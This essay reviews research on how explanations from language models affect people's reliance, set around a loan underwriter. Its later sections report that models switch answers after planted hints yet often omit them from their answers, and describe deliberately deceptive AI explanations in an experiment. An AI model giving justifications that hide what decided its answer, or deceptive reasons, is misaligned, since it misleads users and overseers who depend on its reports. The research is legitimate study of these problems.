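When a language model both makes and explains a recommendation, there is no table to compare its reasons with. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) stress that the supporting details in a model's response describe why the answer is correct, not necessarily why the model gave it. They watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses were at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, especially when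 the responses went step by step or cited sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models strongly rejected this idea.

Suppose a language model recommends declining a loan and gives "two missed payments" as the reason. The underwriter can confirm in the credit file that the applicant missed them, so the reason is true and may be enough to justify declining, but this doesn't show that the model relied on it. To test that, she has to remove the missed payments from the input and run the model again, preferably several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same input. If it still recommends declining, the missed payments weren't necessary for the recommendation, and she should find out what else led to it.

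### Do persuasive narratives help?

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested self-justifications of this kind on 320 people recruited online. Half of the participants judged whether a person earned more than a certain income, using census data, and half judged whether a student would pass a class. GPT-4o made the predictions and was right roughly 70% of the time. Participants saw one of four displays:

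- the prediction alone;
- the prediction with a neutral explanation;
- the prediction with a somewhat persuasive explanation;
- the prediction with an extremely persuasive one, which often used exaggerated or manipulative language.

Each combination of task and display had 40 participants, who made 20 decisions each. The explanation appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to discourage skipping. After every decision, participants learned the right answer.

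The type of display had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), although the researchers had predicted that persuasion would lower it. The display did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). They followed it more with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and the somewhat persuasive explanation had a similar but only marginally significant effect. Reliance seemed to taper off with the extremely persuasive explanation, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

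An exploratory analysis then separated right predictions from wrong ones. In the groups with explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. Participants who saw only the prediction were better at distinguishing right predictions from wrong ones.

Relying more on the AI's advice, both right and wrong, needn't lower accuracy when the AI is right 70% of the time. Reliance on wrong advice would have to rise more than twice as much as reliance on right advice to cancel the gain. A small improvement in accuracy would also be easy to miss with 80 people per display and 20 decisions each. The result therefore doesn't rule out a small improvement, but any improvement would have come from people agreeing with the AI more often rather than judging its advice better.

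Berger and colleagues' pooled results suggested that explanations start to help once people get outcome feedback. Everyone in this study got feedback, but explanations didn't significantly increase the share of people who were more accurate than the AI. That share was 30.0% with the prediction alone, 31.2% with the neutral explanation, and 22.5% and 23.8% with the two persuasive explanations. The differences aren't significant, and 20 decisions may be too few to learn from. Extremely persuasive explanations also made people slower, even though the clock started only after the whole text had appeared.

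### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues followed their observations with an experiment on 308 people to test what a justification should contain. Participants answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional language model that was right on half of them. The model's response gave an answer alone or with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first two, and the final row assumes people would behave the same way with a more accurate model.

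| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Accuracy if the model is right 50% of the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Accuracy if the model is right 90% of the time | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree more with the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, a much rarer result in this field. People agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones at the start because the study deliberately used questions that most people get wrong. Sources alone protected best against errors, but once the model is right more than about 57% of the time, giving people both explanations and sources produces more correct answers overall.

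The benefit appeared even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the model was wrong, those who clicked were right more often (37.0% against 24.2%), but they chose to click, so they may have been more careful to begin with. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. That trust could be misplaced, because language models sometimes invent sources, although the ones in this experiment were real and mostly accurate.

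Contradictions within an explanation also helped people reject wrong answers. One response claimed that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% when the explanations were consistent. Only three explanations had contradictions, and the researchers didn't plant them, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. It still seems unwise for a lender to have software remove contradictions before the underwriter sees them.

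### Explanations that mislead

A false explanation can do more harm than a false answer. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 1,192 Americans rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then revise their ratings after seeing an AI's verdict. Some participants saw only "this is true" or "this is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model. Half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

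A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. People who said they knew the topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines when the AI explained them.

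Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. They hadn't included this comparison in their registered plan, and the difference may partly reflect people's initial beliefs. If someone already doubts a false headline, an honest explanation that confirms the doubt can change their belief only a little.

For an underwriter, the most useful finding is that deceptive explanations of false headlines were less convincing when the conclusion didn't follow from the reasons, although the researchers found no such effect for true headlines. "Decline, because he changed banks in March" may contain a true fact that has nothing to do with repayment. Checking the file wouldn't expose that problem, so the underwriter should also ask whether the reason would matter if it were true.

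### Explaining uncertainty instead of the verdict

If justifying a verdict makes people agree with it, a language model could instead explain why the verdict is uncertain. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which is also a chapter of Sun's thesis, compared these two kinds of explanation in a fact-checking experiment. An open language model gave a verdict on each of eight claims, with a percentage for its certainty, and was right on half of them. The 208 participants decided for each claim whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, with a limit of five minutes.

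One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false, with 31% certainty. The verdict explanation summarised the evidence and quoted a statement that a windmill on a good site could produce that much energy in three years or less. The uncertainty explanation listed passages where the claim and the evidence conflicted or agreed, and described how each had raised or lowered the AI's certainty. A control group saw only a sentence giving the verdict and percentage. All three groups could open the two evidence documents on the same screen.

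| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Difference | 39.3 points | 36.6 points | 37.3 points |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

Reliance didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.164). Participants given the uncertainty explanation relied least on wrong verdicts, but also least on right ones, so it seems to have made them a little more cautious overall. Some participants found it contradictory, which is understandable when the same evidence is given as a reason both for and against certainty.

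The last row resembles the nurse-scheduling study, where people looked less at the plan once they had an explanation. But in this experiment, people who opened less of the evidence were about as good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Warren and colleagues think access to the evidence made up for differences between the explanations. That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it. "Do more research" is also a milder choice than overruling the AI.

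All but three of the 208 people opened a document, whereas most of Kim and colleagues' participants never clicked on a link. The tasks differed, but this may be a reason to show the underwriter the payslip itself rather than a link to it.

### Testing whether reasoning text is faithful

Reasoning text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and researchers test whether it is one by planting a cause they can control:

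1. Ask the language model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user favours a different answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the text mentions the hint.

If a hint changed the model's answer but the model's explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is incomplete. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), an earlier study by Anthropic found that reasoning models mentioned some types of hint as little as 25% of the time.

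Newer tests separate the reasoning text from the answer that the user normally sees. *Lie to Me* (2026) found large gaps between them, and these three models had the most extreme ones:

| Model | Hint mentioned in reasoning text | Hint mentioned in answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

The models mentioned hints that applied social pressure, like the user's opinion, less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. The exact rates are uncertain because deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint takes judgment. Overall faithfulness was 69.7% when measured with one automatic judge and 82.6% with another method.

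*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared a model's reasoning when it gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. These texts were 96% as similar to each other as texts that led to the same answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly when its answer did. This doesn't prove that the reasoning was irrelevant, because two nearly identical texts can still differ in one decisive word. But a reader who finds the steps convincing should know that almost the same steps can come before the opposite conclusion.

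A language model's explanation can leave out the factor that decided its recommendation. Suppose an application file contains a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. The model might recommend declining because of that note but justify it with the debt ratio. The justification would contain nothing false, but the underwriter couldn't tell from it that the note had been decisive. The reasoning text, if the lender lets her read it, is more likely to mention the note, but the note could have influenced the recommendation even if the text doesn't mention it.

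The tests don't show that either the stated reasons or the recommendation is wrong. A high debt ratio may justify declining an application whether or not the model used it. Planted hints are also artificial, and a model that reports them reliably could still leave out other influences, such as the applicant's name.

A lender can run the same test on its own system, for example by adding the manager's note to 200 old files and counting how many recommendations change. It should also run the unchanged files twice, because some recommendations will change by chance. If 30 recommendations change when the note is added and 6 change between the two unchanged runs, the note probably accounts for about 24. Removing such notes from the input would then be a better fix than making the justification more accurate, because the recommendation would otherwise still depend on the manager's opinion.

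### Asking follow-up questions

A chatbot lets an underwriter ask questions about an explanation. This could help because people read more into an explanation than it contains, and better wording doesn't solve that problem. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Each person saw SHAP shares, a counterfactual and individual curves for one applicant.

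Participants mostly read the explanations correctly, but when they wanted information the explanations didn't give, they made up a rule for inferring it. All nine used the shape of the curves to judge which inputs had mattered most, although the curves show only what would happen if an input changed. Seven assumed that the inputs in the counterfactual were the most important. Four used the SHAP shares to predict the effect of changing an input. This is like subtracting the 14 points attributed to a missed payment when correcting it actually lowers the estimate by 20.

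Showing all three explanations together didn't reliably correct these mistakes, and some people thought that agreement between two charts confirmed their misreading. A chatbot that answered each question with the right chart didn't reliably correct the mistakes either, because it never explained why the chart people had been using couldn't answer the question.

The researchers therefore built a chatbot that does this first. A language model works out what the user wants to know and compares it with a written list of what each explanation can and can't show. If the current explanation can't show this, the chatbot says why and presents one that can. Ordinary explanation software calculates all the values, so the language model only has to choose and describe them.

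In an online experiment with 316 people, one group saw an explanation with a short note on what it meant. Another group used a chatbot that only pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third used the full version of the chatbot. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants, without the chatbot's help. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

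| Recognised that they couldn't tell | Explanation only | Chatbot that states limits | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP shares | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Individual curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

With SHAP shares, the full chatbot also raised accuracy on the answerable questions, from 67.6% to 80.4%. That accuracy would have fallen if people had just learned to pick "cannot tell" more often. The chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study and had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants, so some of the benefit may come from extra practice. The experiment measured whether people understood the explanations, not whether they made better decisions with them.

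The explanation people were shown couldn't answer 77.5% of the questions they typed. A lender that logs these questions would learn what its underwriters want to know, and could show them that information from the start.
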